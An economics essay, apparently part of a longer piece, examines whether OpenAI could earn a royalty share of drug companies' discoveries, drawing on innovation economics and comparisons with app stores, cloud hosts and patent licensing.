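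Altman's point about capital is a better reply, because it applies even if OpenAI does not have the best model. A customer that cannot fund a project itself could use a rival's model and find an investor to pay for running it. If other investors would demand 3% of sales for the same money, OpenAI could ask for nearly 3%. But that share would be a return on capital, which OpenAI has to raise itself. A large drug company can probably borrow more cheaply than OpenAI can, so the offer should appeal mainly to small companies with ambitious projects.

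The comparison with Microsoft Word is also weaker than it seems, because a tool's maker can earn a share if the customer cannot replace the tool. Writers already share their royalties with literary agents, who typically take 15%, because a good agent brings them a publisher and a better contract. The same bargaining limit explains why King would not give Microsoft a share of his royalties, since other word processors would serve him about as well.

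### Why inventors often earn little

Economists have studied many cases in which someone other than the inventor made most of the money. Teece (1986) argued that when a technology is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of the "complementary assets" needed to turn it into a product. In medicine, these include laboratories, trial data, regulatory skill and sales staff.

By this reasoning, OpenAI is in a weak position with drug companies, because rivals can match its models within months and the drug companies already own the complementary assets. Anthropic's laboratory and Isomorphic's own drug design are two ways to acquire some of those assets.

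Teece mainly discussed inventions with a single use. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) extends his theory to technologies with many uses, such as lasers and AI, and predicts that their inventors will keep an even smaller share of the gains. One reason is that an inventor would need different complementary assets in every industry. Another is that a technology that suits many markets tends to suit each one less well. For example, a laser made for both drilling and skin treatment is less finely tuned for skin than one made only for skin treatment.

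Their example is Echelon, a Silicon Valley company that launched a networking technology for automated equipment in 1990. It tried to serve factories, homes, transport and utilities at once. Tens of millions of devices used its standard, but another company bought Echelon for only $45 million in 2018.

Part of this problem may not apply to AI models, because a customer can adapt a general model to its own work with instructions and data, which is much cheaper than redesigning a laser. But OpenAI still has no drug trials or medical sales staff, no power stations and no factories to make materials.

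Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, give the best theoretical argument for sharing. They studied technologies such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, which improve over time and lead to inventions in many other industries. The maker receives only part of the benefit that its improvements bring to users, so it invests too little in them. Users also invest too little in their own inventions, because they don't receive all the benefit when those inventions make the technology more valuable to its maker.

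A royalty would give OpenAI a reason to improve its models for drug research. But the money would come from the drug company, which would then have less reason to invest in the drug. The best rate depends on whose investment matters more. The drug company pays for most of the work after discovery, which suggests a low rate.

### Nordhaus's 2%

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, tried to measure how much of the value of innovation innovators keep. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) summarised the result as about 2.2% of the total surplus, which is roughly the value of innovation to society minus the cost of producing it. The remaining 98% goes mostly to consumers through lower prices and better products.

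Nordhaus reached this figure by estimating that innovators at first capture about 7% of the gains, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as others imitate them. If AI models lose their lead faster than that, their makers might keep even less.

Nordhaus's 2% is an average for most of the US economy between 1948 and 2001, inferred from data on productivity and profits. Innovators probably keep a much larger share of the gains from drugs with strong patents. The figure counts only profits above a normal return on investment. It also measures how gains are divided between innovators and everyone else, whereas a royalty gives one innovator part of another's income. It therefore doesn't predict a 2% royalty on sales, and the similarity is a coincidence. Nordhaus's result does make it unlikely that OpenAI's income will match the value of its models to society, a match that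 Friar's principle might lead a hopeful investor to expect.

### How the internet evolved

Friar defended the proposal in her January post by writing, "That is how the internet evolved." Some internet companies did evolve that way, but not the ones OpenAI most resembles when it sells tokens to a drug company.

Network operators mostly charge a monthly fee or charge for data. Gambardella and colleagues mention that 3G and 4G networks made mobile services such as Facebook possible, yet mobile operators received no share of Facebook's advertising income. Cloud hosts charge mainly for storage and computing. Netflix ran its service on Amazon's computers and paid for what it used, but did not owe Amazon a percentage of its subscription revenue.

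App stores and marketplaces are the main exceptions. Apple has usually taken 30% of what customers pay for apps and digital goods in its App Store, or 15% when the developer is smaller. Amazon charges independent sellers a percentage of each sale, often 8% to 15%.

| Business | Usual charge | What the customer loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | Monthly fee or data used | A connection that others also sell |
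| Cloud host | Storage and computing used | Time and money spent moving |
| App store | Share of sales | Access to the phone's owners |
| Marketplace | Share of sales | Access to its shoppers |
| AI model in drug research | Tokens or subscriptions | The model's lead over its rivals |

App stores and marketplaces can charge a commission because they control access to buyers. For years, an app developer who refused Apple's terms could not sell an app to most iPhone owners. A marketplace with many shoppers attracts sellers, who attract more shoppers, so it is hard for a new marketplace to compete.

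These companies also usually handle the payment. Apple, for example, knows about each sale and can deduct its commission before paying the developer, so it does not have to determine which of its tools helped to create the app. But patients, hospitals and insurers do not buy drugs through ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to rely on the drug company to report its sales.

Qualcomm has charged phone makers a royalty, set as a percentage of each phone's price, because they could not build a phone that worked with the networks without its patents. Stanford was in a similar position with gene splicing, but OpenAI is not.

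OpenAI could imitate the app stores more easily in shopping. OpenAI says its models had reached more than a billion active users by July, and a shop that wants to sell to those users inside ChatGPT might well accept a commission. Friar's comparison therefore fits commerce, which she mentioned in the same post, better than it fits discoveries.

Even that kind of power attracts regulators. EU law has required Apple to allow rival app stores since 2024, because of complaints about its control over developers.

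### Would sharing be good for the public?

Supporters of value sharing can argue that it would pay for expensive research. Friar wrote in July that income from wider use lets OpenAI invest in the next generation of models. If the few customers with very profitable discoveries paid more, OpenAI could charge everyone else less, or pay for research that no customer would fund alone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory gives this argument some support, since it predicts too little investment when a technology's maker gets no share of its customers' gains.

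Sharing could also help laboratories with little money. Under Altman's version, a university group with no budget for computing could start right away and pay only if it succeeded. This would matter most for very large projects, because ordinary use is already cheap. At the September price of GPT-6 Luna, having the model read 100 million tokens costs $10.

A company that depends on royalties will prefer drugs that sell. It has good reason to give free computing to a laboratory working on obesity, but little reason to help one working on a tropical disease whose patients cannot pay. Grants, such as those from the OpenAI Foundation, are better suited to the second laboratory.

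Critics can object that sharing in customers' gains would concentrate income. A company whose models helped with most new medicines could collect a small percentage from a whole industry, and then do the same in energy and materials. A 2% royalty on $1 trillion of drug sales would bring in $20 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026. Close competition makes this unlikely, because customers would choose another model rather than pay the royalty. The risk would become serious if one company gained a long lead or its customers could no longer leave. Competition authorities would then have a strong reason to examine its royalties.

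Drug prices would probably rise less than critics fear. The earlier pill costs $5 to make and sells for $100. If $100 is the most profitable price, a 2% royalty would raise that price to between $100.05 and $102, depending on how quickly buyers drop out as the price rises. Patients would lose more if stacked royalties led the company to abandon a drug. They could still benefit overall if better models brought more drugs to market, since competing treatments tend to push prices down.
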